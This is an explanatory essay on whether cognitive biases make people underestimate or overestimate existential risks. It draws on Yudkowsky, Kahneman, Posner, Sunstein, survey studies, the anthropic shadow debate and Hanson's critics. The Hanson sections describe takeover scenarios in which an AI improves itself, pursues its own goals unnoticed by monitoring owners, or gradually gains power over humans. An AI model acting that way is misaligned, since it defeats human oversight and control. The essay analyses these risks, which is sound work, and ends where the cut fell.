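# Do cognitive biases make people underestimate or overestimate existential risks such as AI?

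## Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that biases hide existential risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, a very large asteroid impact and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. No such catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases, as insurers do with house fires. People have to rely on judgment, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people misjudge probabilities in systematic ways. Researchers disagree about whether those errors make people worry too little or too much about existential risks.

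The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) that people, including experts, are prone to neglect threats to humanity's survival. He applied findings from the heuristics-and-biases programme, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer quickly, and a bias is the systematic error it produces when it fails. Almost all his evidence came from experiments on other subjects, such as floods, birds and dice, because psychologists had not yet done many experiments on existential risk.

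"Neglect" of a risk can mean underestimating it or responding weakly to it. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand when the evidence supports one in ten has made an error in the estimate. Someone who accepts the one in ten and carries on as before has estimated correctly, and any fault lies in how much they care about the danger or do about it. Better information can correct an estimate but may not change a response. A weak response also isn't always an error, because how much people should give up to protect the future is partly a moral question. Yudkowsky lists both kinds of failure together, and his case looks rather different when they are separated.

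### Availability

Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether more English words begin with R or have R as their third letter. Most people wrongly said that more begin with R, because words like "rope" come to mind more easily than words like "park".

The most important cases for Yudkowsky's argument come from flood plains, where people often refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. Robert Kates, who studied them in 1962, called them "very much prisoners of their experience" because they didn't think it worth guarding against losses larger than those from floods they had recently lived through. Later work by Kates and two colleagues found that dams and levees make floods rarer but increase average yearly damage, because people feel safe and take fewer precautions, which makes each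 remaining flood much more destructive.

From this Yudkowsky infers that small hazards teach people the wrong lesson about large ones. A society used to minor disasters treats them as the worst that can happen, and a society protected from minor disasters prepares for nothing. Humanity has never met an extinction event, so people may tend to underestimate the risk of one. (He notes that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano, more than 70,000 years ago, may have come close, but it happened long before writing and nobody remembers it.)

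Yudkowsky argues by analogy, and he hedges the argument. Researchers could compare the flood damage residents expected with the damage that followed. Nobody knows the true risk of extinction, so the claim that people underestimate it rests on the proposed mechanism alone. That mechanism also requires that no examples come to mind, which is doubtful for AI, as his own remarks about films show.

### Scope neglect

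Scope neglect means caring or paying hardly more when the number of victims grows many times over. In the best-known demonstration, from 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much extra tax they would pay for nets over oil ponds where migrating birds drown each year. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000, another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

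Kahneman and his co-authors explained the result by suggesting that the question makes people picture one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil. Their feelings about that picture determine how much they offer, and the number of birds has little effect. Alternatively, people may pay enough to give themselves a warm glow, or they may have a fixed amount in mind for "the environment" and offer it to any environmental cause. The effect also occurs when human lives are at risk. When researchers raised the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of 600, people's willingness to pay rose by a factor of four.

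In these experiments, the researchers supplied the numbers, and people failed to scale their concern to them. Scope neglect therefore affects how strongly people respond to a harm, not how likely they think it is. Someone could estimate the chance of extinction accurately and still feel roughly the same about eight billion deaths as about eight million.

### Conjunctions and disjunctions

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging a detailed story more probable than a less detailed event that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, outspoken and concerned with social justice, and asked 88 students to rank statements about her. 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional analysts at a forecasting congress made the same error. One group judged the probability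 that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the probability of both such a break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher figures.

A related error concerns chains and lists of events. People overestimate the chance that many likely things will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will. Yudkowsky gives the example of seven events at 90% each, and of seven at 10% each, without working out the answers. If the events are independent, they are:

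- all seven 90% events occur: 0.9⁷ ≈ 48%
- at least one of the seven 10% events occurs: 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

Both answers come from the same multiplication, because an event with a 10% chance of happening has a 90% chance of not happening. Most people would guess well above 48% for the first and well below 52% for the second.

Extinction could come from any of several causes, including one that nobody has thought of, so a person who considers each cause separately and finds it unlikely may underestimate the total risk. By contrast, a claim that a technology is safe may depend on five separate safeguards all working. Each safeguard added to such a claim makes it sound more convincing, even though it is another thing that can fail.

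This part of the chapter bears most directly on the estimate, but the 52% depends entirely on the 10% assumed for each risk, which the rule for combining probabilities can't supply. Seven independent risks of 0.1% add up to about 0.7%, and calling that "very unlikely" would not be a great mistake. The rule also weakens some pessimistic arguments, since a catastrophe that requires seven independent steps, each 90% likely, has only about a 48% chance of happening.

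### Feelings, confidence and bystanders

Another of the mechanisms Yudkowsky describes is the affect heuristic, in which an overall good or bad feeling about a technology stands in for separate judgments of its risks and benefits. Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power that had no logical bearing on their dangers, and found that favourable information lowered people's sense of the risk. A technology may therefore seem safe just because it promises a great deal. Yudkowsky says he made this mistake himself when he expected the largest benefits of all from AI and felt no anxiety about it. The heuristic also makes technologies that people dislike look more dangerous than they are.

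Overconfidence can also lead people to either underestimate or overestimate risks. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answers to factual questions, but 42.6% of the answers fell outside those ranges instead of the expected 2% or so. Experts who put the odds of a disaster at a million to one without data or a well-tested model therefore deserve little trust, and Yudkowsky suggests reading such odds as closer to twenty to one. Confident forecasts of danger deserve little trust for the same reason. Yudkowsky recalls giving a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, a statement he came to regard as "complete gibberish".

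In a social psychology experiment on bystander apathy, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people sat. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People in groups fail to act partly because each hopes someone else will, and partly because each sees calm faces and concludes that there is no emergency. Only the second reason involves misjudging the danger. Yudkowsky thinks both happen when people ask why, if the danger is real, nobody is doing more about it.

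### Errors that inflate fear, and the final caution

Much of the chapter's evidence suggests that biases can also make people overestimate dangers. In early research on availability, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1978 that people badly overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Their subjects thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study compared these errors with coverage in two newspapers and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89, so people tended to overestimate the causes of death that newspapers reported often. This evidence suggests that people will overestimate a danger that is rare, dramatic and constantly in the news.

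The conjunction fallacy also makes vivid scenarios seem more likely than they are. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster. On AI, he objects to journalists who bring up the *Terminator* films as though they were a historical precedent. He calls this generalising from fictional evidence, in which people recall a film as if it were a memory and anchor their forecasts on it. But he also suggests that films lull people, because in films somebody usually saves the world, so it is unclear whether films make people overestimate or underestimate the risk.

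Yudkowsky thinks the main hazard of studying biases is that each side in a dispute can invoke the ones that suit it. Motivated scepticism means holding unwelcome conclusions to a higher standard than welcome ones. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge tested it with arguments about gun control and affirmative action, and found that politically knowledgeable people were more prone to it because they could raise more objections to arguments they disliked. Learning a list of biases likewise gives people more objections to raise.

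Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky gives a "final caution" that any true and uncomfortable idea will resemble some known psychological error, so the resemblance proves nothing. Critics might be right to call a novel about an asteroid strike apocalyptic and immature, but they would have to study astronomy to learn how often asteroids hit the Earth. He argues that people should show where an opponent has the facts wrong before accusing them of bias, and that if there are no factual errors, the psychology doesn't matter. He allows that some accusations of bias are useful. Someone who alleges a conjunction fallacy, for example, has to list the details that make the story improbable, and people can then argue about those details.

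The caution applies to his own thesis. A list of biases that could hide a large risk is a reason to look harder, but it isn't evidence that the risk is large.

### Does extinction change how people think?

Yudkowsky makes one claim specifically about extinction. He suspects that disasters on this scale trigger "a different mode of thinking", in which people no longer see deaths as bad and treat the end of the world as a matter of literary taste. He writes that people who would never hurt a child hear of a threat to the whole species and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He calls this an anecdotal observation and asks for experiments.

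In the first survey in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans about human extinction. Of these, 78% called it bad, and the average rating of how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it was 6.0 on a seven-point scale. Only a minority, though a sizeable one, sounded like the people in Yudkowsky's anecdote.

Schubert and colleagues' main experiment adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order, as most did, then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% to 100%. Someone who counts deaths will choose the first step, while someone who thinks mainly about the future that extinction would cut off will choose the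 second, since humanity could recover from an 80% loss. The researchers gave other groups altered versions of the question, and ran the whole experiment on 1,251 British and then 855 American participants.

| Version of the question | British participants who found the step to extinction worse | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question about people | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
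| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The American result for sterility narrowly missed statistical significance, but the other differences from the plain question were significant in both countries. Among Oxford students, 37% found the step to extinction worse on the plain question, and 77% did when the question described a happy future. Among people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, 24 out of 28 found that step worse even on the plain question.

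These results don't fit well with the idea that extinction puts people into a special mode of thinking in which deaths no longer count. Most people seem to think about extinction as they would about any great disaster. They picture the victims and feel for them, so the death of 80% of people seems nearly as terrible as the death of everyone. More people notice that something has ended for good when nobody dies or when the victims are zebras. If people are making a mistake here, it is treating extinction too much like other catastrophes.

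People who don't see extinction as uniquely bad may not be making a mistake. Parfit thought the second step was far worse, but someone who believes that morality concerns people who actually exist can disagree without being confused. The reminder's effect is stronger evidence of neglect. The reminder contained little that participants couldn't have worked out for themselves, yet it roughly doubled the share who saw extinction as uniquely bad. Either way, the experiment concerns people's response to extinction, since participants were never asked how probable it is.

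In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked participants how likely they thought extinction was. They also repeated the simpler question of whether it would be bad, but not the comparison between 80% and 100%. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample called extinction within the next century bad, a slightly lower share than before. The median estimate of its probability this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, so these participants were not treating extinction as impossible just because they had never seen it. Such estimates can change a good deal with the wording of the question, though, and in an earlier survey by other researchers only about 3% of participants expected extinction within a hundred years.

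The same people did not make preventing extinction their top priority. Americans ranked it sixth of eight social goals, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. Asked how likely extinction would have to be to become the top priority, the median American answered 30% and the median Chinese participant 40%. Coleman and colleagues then tried to shift these views. One group first considered a threat to a single city of a million people, which lowered the probability they required before extinction should come first from 20% to 9.5%. Another group took a short course in weighing probabilities against stakes, which lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%. Neither group changed how it prioritized extinction against other causes. People's estimates of the risk and their response to it can evidently change independently, and a campaign that raised the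 estimates might change very little else.

People can also neglect existential risks without making any mistake. Safety from extinction is a public good, as Schubert and colleagues mention and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord stress. A country that pays to reduce the risk also protects countries that pay nothing, and cannot withhold the benefit from them, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Future generations would gain the most, but they cannot vote or pay. Bostrom also complains that researchers have largely left the distant future to theology and fiction. A government could estimate the risk accurately, feel appropriately alarmed, and still spend too little. That would fit another finding by Coleman and colleagues, that the median American thought the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and ought to spend 11%.

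### The anthropic shadow

The historical record may also lead people to underestimate existential risks. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) point out in *Anthropic Shadow* that people can only find themselves in a world where past disasters left someone alive. The record therefore has a selection effect, a distortion caused by limits on what people can observe.

Suppose a catastrophe strikes in some period with probability P, and that observers survive it with probability Q. Two kinds of history leave observers at the end: those with no catastrophe, which have probability 1 − P, and those with a catastrophe that people survived, which have probability PQ. Among all the histories with survivors, the share that contain the catastrophe is

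PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening (P = 0.5) and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1), the formula gives 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. Survivors would therefore find an eruption in their past only 9% of the time, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the record understates the danger by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q falls towards zero, so on their view a clean record offers no reassurance about events that would certainly kill everyone.

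Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The 9% is what survivors should expect to find if they already know that the true chance is 50%. A risk analyst instead knows what the record contains and wants to find the true chance. Thomas imagines a man who flips a coin many times to learn whether it is fair, beside a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads but never barks during these flips. If the man knew the coin was fair but hadn't looked at the results, he would expect fewer heads than usual because the dog was silent. Once he has counted the heads, the silence is no further evidence about the coin, and he should simply trust the count. In this analogy, heads are eruptions and barks are fatal eruptions.

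Long survival is evidence that dangerous events are rare, and over a long record this evidence cancels the distortion that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Thomas argues that this holds even though humans could not have observed an eruption that killed everyone. He imagines a Martian whose existence never depended on the Earth's volcanoes. She would take the same geological record at face value, and a human who knows the same facts has no reason to conclude anything else. Thomas concedes that a full analysis depends on disputed questions about what people may infer from their own existence, but his objection looks right for the simple model that both papers use.

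The dispute hardly matters for AI. The shadow, if it exists, distorts frequencies estimated from a long natural record, such as impact craters or volcanic ash. Ćirković and colleagues say that people can generally learn little about human-made hazards from deep history. They make one exception, for the fear that a particle accelerator might set off a physical process that destroys the Earth, because cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years. Advanced AI has no such natural counterpart. With almost no past record, there is no frequency to correct upwards or downwards, so an estimate of the danger has to come from arguments about how the technology works and how people will use it.

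## Kahneman, Posner and Sunstein on errors in both directions

Kahneman, whose work with Tversky supplied much of Yudkowsky's evidence, took questions at the 2012 Singularity Summit, a conference named for the emergence of greater-than-human intelligence. In *Q&A* (2012), he discussed how well people can judge the distant future. Nobody asked him whether AI is dangerous, and he did not say whether people worry about it too much or too little. His answers bear on that question only indirectly, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

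### Optimism and belief in scenarios

An audience member asked which biases matter most for success in life. Kahneman named optimism, though he said he hadn't studied it himself. Optimists are more likely to become influential, and they tend to overestimate their control over their surroundings. That helps them persuade others and get things done, but it sometimes gets everyone into trouble. He doubted that training could change people's attraction to forceful, confident leaders. He thought organisations could compensate by making dissent legitimate and protecting pessimists, although nobody likes to hear them.

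If this holds for AI, the people running AI projects will tend to overrate their ability to control what they build, and so will underestimate the danger. But a developer may also be too optimistic about how soon her system will match human ability. That makes dangerous AI seem closer than it is, so people who believe her timetable may overestimate the risk over the next few years.

When the moderator later asked for a checklist of biases for people thinking about the singularity, Kahneman offered one, "believing in scenarios". He said people judge stories about the future by how coherent they are and whether an alternative comes to mind, so a few stories dominate their expectations. Such stories, he said, have almost always turned out wrong. He found the singularity story especially appealing because it looks inevitable, but added that "inevitable things don't always happen".

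That remark counts most directly against confident predictions of superhuman AI, including predictions of doom. The error resembles the conjunction fallacy but also involves failing to imagine other outcomes, and reassuring stories have the same weakness. For example, someone may expect companies to notice dangerous behaviour in testing, fix it, and release only safe systems. This scenario is coherent and has several steps, and if they can't picture it failing, they may wrongly take that as evidence that it won't. Someone else may find each of three AI disaster stories far-fetched, but this tells them little about a disaster nobody has described. If something unexpected usually happens, it could as easily be worse than the stories as better.

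### Long-range prediction and the outside view

Kahneman told the audience that he had "grave doubts about long-term prediction of any kind". Before trusting an expert, he said, people should ask whether expertise is possible in the subject and whether the expert has had enough feedback to learn from. Feedback is poorest on the most important questions. The effects of an economic policy, for example, take years to appear, and economists then argue about what caused them. Even people who could get feedback often ignore it. Stock-picking firms rarely check whether the stocks they rejected did better than the ones they bought. Nobody has had feedback on forecasts that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe or that it will be safe.

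The moderator then quoted Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, who said that people overestimate the effects of a technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Kahneman agreed that people are better at short-range prediction. But he thought that whether people can make long-range predictions depends mainly on whether the world is predictable, and much less on the human mind. If he is right, a person free of every bias might still be unable to tell whether the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 1% or 20%. That is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure whether a catastrophe will happen.

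He applied the doubt to himself when he was asked at the end whether AI might help correct human biases. He declined to guess, and recalled that a logician who had taught him was once asked when a computer would understand language. "Never," the logician answered. "And by 'never' I mean at least 20 years."

One defence against a persuasive story is the outside view, which means predicting from how similar past cases turned out rather than from the particulars of the current case (the inside view). Kahneman gave the example of a physician who forms an impression by looking at a patient and then checks it against statistics. He expected that people would have to adopt the outside view as a deliberate procedure, since it isn't intuitive.

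The physician has records of thousands of patients, and doctors roughly agree on which of them are similar. A forecaster of AI risk has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to compare AI with, and the estimate depends largely on that choice. No major technology has yet caused human extinction, and every prediction that the world was about to end has failed, but societies that met far more powerful ones have often fared very badly. Advanced AI resembles each of these classes in some ways and differs from each in ways that could matter.

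Agreeing to compare AI with earlier technologies would not remove the difficulty. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for estimating a probability from few cases. If an outcome has occurred in s of n past cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

A forecaster who counts 20 major technologies and no extinctions gets 1/22, or about 4.5%. Another who divides the same history into 200 technologies gets 1/202, or about 0.5%, despite knowing the same facts about AI. To defend either count, they would have to argue about what makes a technology comparable to AI, which means using the inside view again. Hanson's case against AI fears also relies on past cases, so it has the same problem.

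### Exponential change

Kahneman said more about AI in Tim Adams's *Guardian* interview *Clearly AI is going to win* (2021). Discussing the spread of Covid-19, he called exponential phenomena "almost impossible for us to grasp" because people have lived in a more or less linear world. He included himself, and told Sara Frueh (2022) that early in the pandemic he had been about to fly to France when the country had only a hundred cases.

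Suppose cases have just risen from 50 to 100 in three days. Someone who expects another 50 every three days will predict 600 after a month. If cases instead keep doubling every three days, there will be 102,400.

His remarks about AI, quoted in Mind Matters (2021), were slightly different. He said that the technology was developing "very rapidly, possibly exponentially", but that "people are linear" and would find it hard to adapt. Although he had just said that he had learned never to make forecasts, he expected "massive disruption" and thought AI was clearly going to win against human intelligence. NDTV's report of the interview combined the two passages, which made his comment on grasping exponential growth seem to be about AI. The "rather frightening scenarios" he mentioned were about what would happen to human leaders if an AI had far better business judgment, not about extinction.

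Still, people's trouble grasping exponential growth is a good reason to expect some underestimation. If AI's abilities grow exponentially, people who extend a straight line will underestimate future systems. But the chance of catastrophe also depends on what those systems do and whether people can control them, and neither can be worked out from a growth curve. Exponential growth also doesn't continue forever. An epidemic, for example, slows as it runs out of people to infect.

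### Posner on dangers too strange to take seriously

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge known for applying economics to law, argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that people neglect catastrophic risks. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, Posner attributes this neglect partly to psychological and cultural factors that make it hard to think clearly about such risks. Parson identifies three other main claims in the book: the risks are likely enough to deserve serious study, cost-benefit analysis can help even when the numbers are very rough, and this analysis supports doing substantially more than governments were doing.

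Part of Posner's explanation is what he called the "imagination cost". In a talk summarised by Resources for the Future (2005), an American research institute, he described such hazards as "too weird for most people to take seriously" until they see the results for themselves, as they did with the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005) reported that he also thought science fiction lulls people, because the catastrophes in it often don't happen. Yudkowsky suggested much the same about films.

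In his review, *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), the risk psychologist Baruch Fischhoff wrote that Posner's conclusions in this part of the book often didn't match Fischhoff's own reading of the research on judgment. He also questioned the main argument, asking how Posner can know that people are doing too little about these risks if nobody knows how large they are.

Posner's account of institutions is stronger because it does not require anyone to misjudge a probability. He gave it in a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which also contains Yudkowsky's chapter. Suppose a tsunami that kills 250,000 people strikes once a century on average. That averages 2,500 deaths a year, enough to justify moderately priced precautions such as warning systems and teaching coastal residents the signs. But with a 1% chance each year, the probability that it strikes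 within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. A politician who expects to leave office by then will probably never be held responsible for ignoring it. Officials also have too many possible disasters to consider, so they ignore those below some threshold. Small countries wait for large ones to act, and large ones hesitate because acting would reward the small ones for waiting.

To test whether spending matches a danger, Posner proposed what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. If a government spends C each year to avert a loss of L, it is behaving as though the yearly probability were about

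P = C / L.

Posner applied this to an asteroid two kilometres wide that would kill 1.5 billion people, a loss he put at $3 quadrillion. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids, which would match the expected loss only if the probability of impact were roughly 1 in 800 million. The estimated probability was about 1 in 250,000, some 3,000 times higher.

Parson found the conclusion about asteroids persuasive but the method weak. Low spending doesn't show that a government thinks a disaster unlikely, because the right amount to spend is zero if nothing can reduce the risk, however likely the disaster is, and small if a cheap measure can remove the risk entirely. The method also needs an independent estimate of the probability for comparison. Astronomers can supply one for asteroids by tracking them and studying old craters, but nobody has an equivalent for AI.

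Posner gave AI little attention. The publisher's description of his book, reproduced by Labyrinth Books, lists "conquest by superintelligent robots" among possible extinction events. But according to Parson, Posner quickly set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. Peter (2005), reviewing the book on the Bayesian Investor Blog, was disappointed by this and guessed that Posner saw an engineering problem that better laws would do little to solve. Posner's brief treatment of AI could be an instance of the neglect he described, but it could equally be a sensible choice of priorities for a book written in 2004, though more than two decades have passed since then.

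Books of this kind may also exaggerate the danger. Bostrom (2009) compared several authors' views of humanity's prospects. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees thought the odds of surviving this century were no better than even. Posner gave no number but called the risk "significant", and Bostrom himself had earlier written that any figure below 25% for this century would be misguided. Bostrom acknowledged that publication bias might inflate such estimates, since people who think extinction is unlikely have less reason to write a book about it.

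### Sunstein on probability neglect

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later wrote *Noise* with Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, described probability neglect in a 2002 essay of that name. People who make this error react to how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is, which can make them panic about a danger or dismiss it completely.

His clearest evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Others imagined a chance of losing $20. The median answers were:

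| Outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid far more to avoid losing money when the loss was nearly certain, but the probability hardly affected what they paid to avoid a shock. If $10 is the right price for avoiding a 99% chance of a shock, a proportional price for avoiding a 1% chance would be about ten cents, and people offered seventy times that. Rottenstreich and Hsee found a related pattern with prizes, where people preferred the less emotional prize when they were certain to get it and the more emotional one when the chance was low. Hopes can therefore distort choices in the same way as fears.

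Sunstein's own experiment gave weaker support to his prediction that a gruesome description would make people less sensitive to probability. He asked 83 law students how much they would hypothetically pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, and each student saw only one probability. With a plain description of the cancer, the average offer was 173% higher for a risk of 1 in 100,000 than for a risk of 1 in a million. With a gruesome description, it was 81% higher. The difference fit his prediction but wasn't statistically significant. Both increases were far below the 900% expected if payments rose in proportion to risk.

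People can also neglect probability by treating a small risk as zero. In insurance experiments that Sunstein cites, people offered little or nothing when the risk was below some threshold, and much more than the expected loss when the risk was above it. In another study, researchers told people that their chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Small risks add up over many trips. Fischhoff notes that perhaps one trip in five million ends in a fatal accident, but about one American in a hundred dies in traffic.

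Sunstein describes risks as "on-screen" or "off-screen". Someone who finds an AI catastrophe absurd may treat a 1% chance of it as zero, while someone who can picture it vividly may react almost as if it were certain. Zeckhauser and Sunstein call panic and passivity opposite ends of a spectrum. A film or an alarming news story could move a person from passivity to panic without changing their estimate of the probability.

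Probability neglect therefore affects how people respond to a risk, whereas availability makes them misjudge how likely it is. Correcting people's estimates may not change a response caused by probability neglect. This may partly explain why Coleman and colleagues lowered people's estimates of extinction risk without changing the priority they gave it, though those people may simply have cared more about other causes.

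Sunstein also reports an error that does affect estimates of risk. W. Kip Viscusi gave people conflicting accounts of a danger, one from industry and one from government, and found that they gave more weight to the alarming account whichever source it came from. In other studies, discussing a low-probability risk made people more worried even when most of the discussion was reassuring. These findings suggest that a public argument between experts about AI could raise fears regardless of who had the better case.

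Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, emphasise overreaction. They start from the premise that most terrible events have tiny probabilities, and conclude that people often exaggerate the benefits of preventing them. The premise is reasonable for shark attacks and plane crashes, but people disagree about whether it holds for AI. Intense alarm is an overreaction to a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but may be proportionate to a one-in-ten chance.

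It can be hard to tell whether people are overestimating a risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving had killed far more people per mile. Sunstein holds that probability neglect explains much of why ordinary people fear terrorism more than experts do. But Fischhoff, in his review of Posner's book, uses the choice to drive as an example of how hard risks are to estimate, because reasonable people could believe at the time that the old statistics no longer applied to aviation. Sunstein also concedes that when people cannot assign probabilities at all, they might do well to focus on the worst case. Someone who fears AI but cannot put a number on the danger may therefore be reasoning sensibly, unless they are ignoring better evidence about its probability.

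## Hanson's case that AI fears are inflated, and the replies

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has been arguing with Yudkowsky about AI since at least 2008, when they debated it on the blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks many fears of AI are unfounded or overblown. He considers the most feared scenario very improbable, and he thinks people fear AI because they dislike change and distrust minds unlike their own. Either claim could be right while the other is wrong, so a reader who finds the psychological explanation insulting still has to answer the argument about probability.

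### The argument against a sudden takeover

Hanson's main target in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, is a scenario nicknamed "foom", in which one AI system improves itself so quickly that it overpowers everyone else. He says it requires several things to be true together:

- An AI finds a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method.
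- The method works on a very wide range of tasks and through many orders of magnitude of improvement.
- The AI becomes an agent that acts to achieve its own goals, where it might have remained a tool.
- Those goals change radically as it grows.
- The project keeps its powerful technology secret for a long time.
- The owners, who test and monitor the system heavily, fail to notice the change in its goals.

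Hanson puts the chance of all this at "much less than one percent". He thinks sudden leaps, broadly useful technologies and long-kept secrets are each quite rare, so a technology that combined all three would be rarer still.

He gives no figures for the separate conditions, but none has to be very unlikely for the total to be that low. If each of the six had a 46% chance once the earlier ones held, the chance of all six holding would be about 0.9% (0.46⁶ ≈ 0.009). Here the rule for chains of events from Yudkowsky's chapter counts against a prediction of doom.

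The words "once the earlier ones held" matter a great deal because the conditions may be related. If a sudden leap and a broad improvement each have a 10% chance and are unrelated, the chance of both is 1%. But if a leap in an AI's ability to improve itself would almost always make it better at everything else too, the chance of both is nearly 10%. Critics also point out that an AI's goals don't have to change as it grows if they were wrong from the start. Dropping the condition that they change raises the total in the example to 0.46⁵, or about 2%. Companies now sell AI systems designed to work as agents, which makes the condition about agents easier to meet than it looked in 2023, although an agent that carries out a customer's task may have no goals of its own.

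In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) also argues from history. He accepts that the rise of humans, farming and industry may each have come from a single innovation. But he says those were the three biggest innovations ever, and each time a large part of the relevant world grew together. He thinks past trends suggest that the next such change would take roughly a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal problems. Three cases are very few to forecast from, though, and the forecast depends on AI belonging in the same category, which is the usual difficulty with the outside view.

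Liron Shapira, who debated Hanson on his own podcast, Doom Debates, challenges Hanson's historical argument in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. Hanson told him that growth has depended less on inventing things than on spreading inventions from person to person, so it is hard for a small part of the world to outgrow the rest for long. Shapira answers that a discovery could spread through a single giant AI in under a millisecond. He adds that the whole world has not grown together, since apes have lost their habitat and horses stopped sharing in economic growth when people no longer needed them for transport.

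Shapira's examples show that Hanson's trend is no guarantee for humans, but they don't show that a sudden takeover is likely. An AI that shares discoveries instantly may still have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to be built. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* seeks a stronger conclusion from computer science. It argues that fairly simple AI designs could plan effectively for almost any goal, and sees no reason why reaching the first one should take long, but even a simple design can take a long time to find.

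Whether Hanson's practical advice is sound also depends on the speed of change. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he said it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and the resources have other uses. That is reasonable if trouble develops slowly and visibly, but otherwise the information may arrive too late to use.

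### Losing control gradually

Hanson's figure covers only foom, and AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways. The future he considers most likely is "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply competing AIs and change is rapid but mostly gradual. Firms test their systems because they bear most of the harm from mistakes. Even so, he thinks AIs might slowly become richer than humans, for example by being more patient or more productive. Where owners can't follow what an AI is doing, it may also use its powers for its own benefit, as human managers sometimes do. Humans might then live comfortably but no longer run their civilisation.

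Hanson takes a sudden loss of jobs more seriously than foom. If AIs came to dominate the economy quickly, most people would lose their ability to earn a living and might starve without enough charity. He thinks this "likely enough to be worth considering", and suggests insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if machines suddenly took most jobs.

Both the insurance and the comfortable retirement depend on AIs continuing to respect human property. Hanson thinks they would, for the same reasons that people do. Working adults could gang up on retirees and take their savings, but they fear being punished, and they fear that a first seizure would lead to others in which they are the victims. But working adults also expect to retire one day, and no AI expects to become human, which makes the comparison weaker than it looks.

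In a January 2024 essay on Hanson's views, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that laws and social pressure would keep protecting humans once AIs held most of the hard power. Hanson argues that firms will train AIs to fit into a human economy, and Carlsmith thinks he infers too quickly from this that AIs will have values like ours. A reader of the essay defended Hanson by arguing that AIs would have no more reason to unite against humans than clever people have to unite against everyone else. Another reader replied that if few of the AIs had good values, humans might fare much the same even if the AIs never united.

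The largest gap in Hanson's case, raised in these replies, is that humans could lose control over decades as competing firms hand more and more decisions to machines, even if none of his six conditions holds. Whether that would count as an existential catastrophe depends partly on values. Hanson describes AIs as humanity's descendants and can accept a future in which they take over peacefully. Someone who shares all his forecasts could still call that future a permanent and drastic loss.

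### Fear of change and fear of difference

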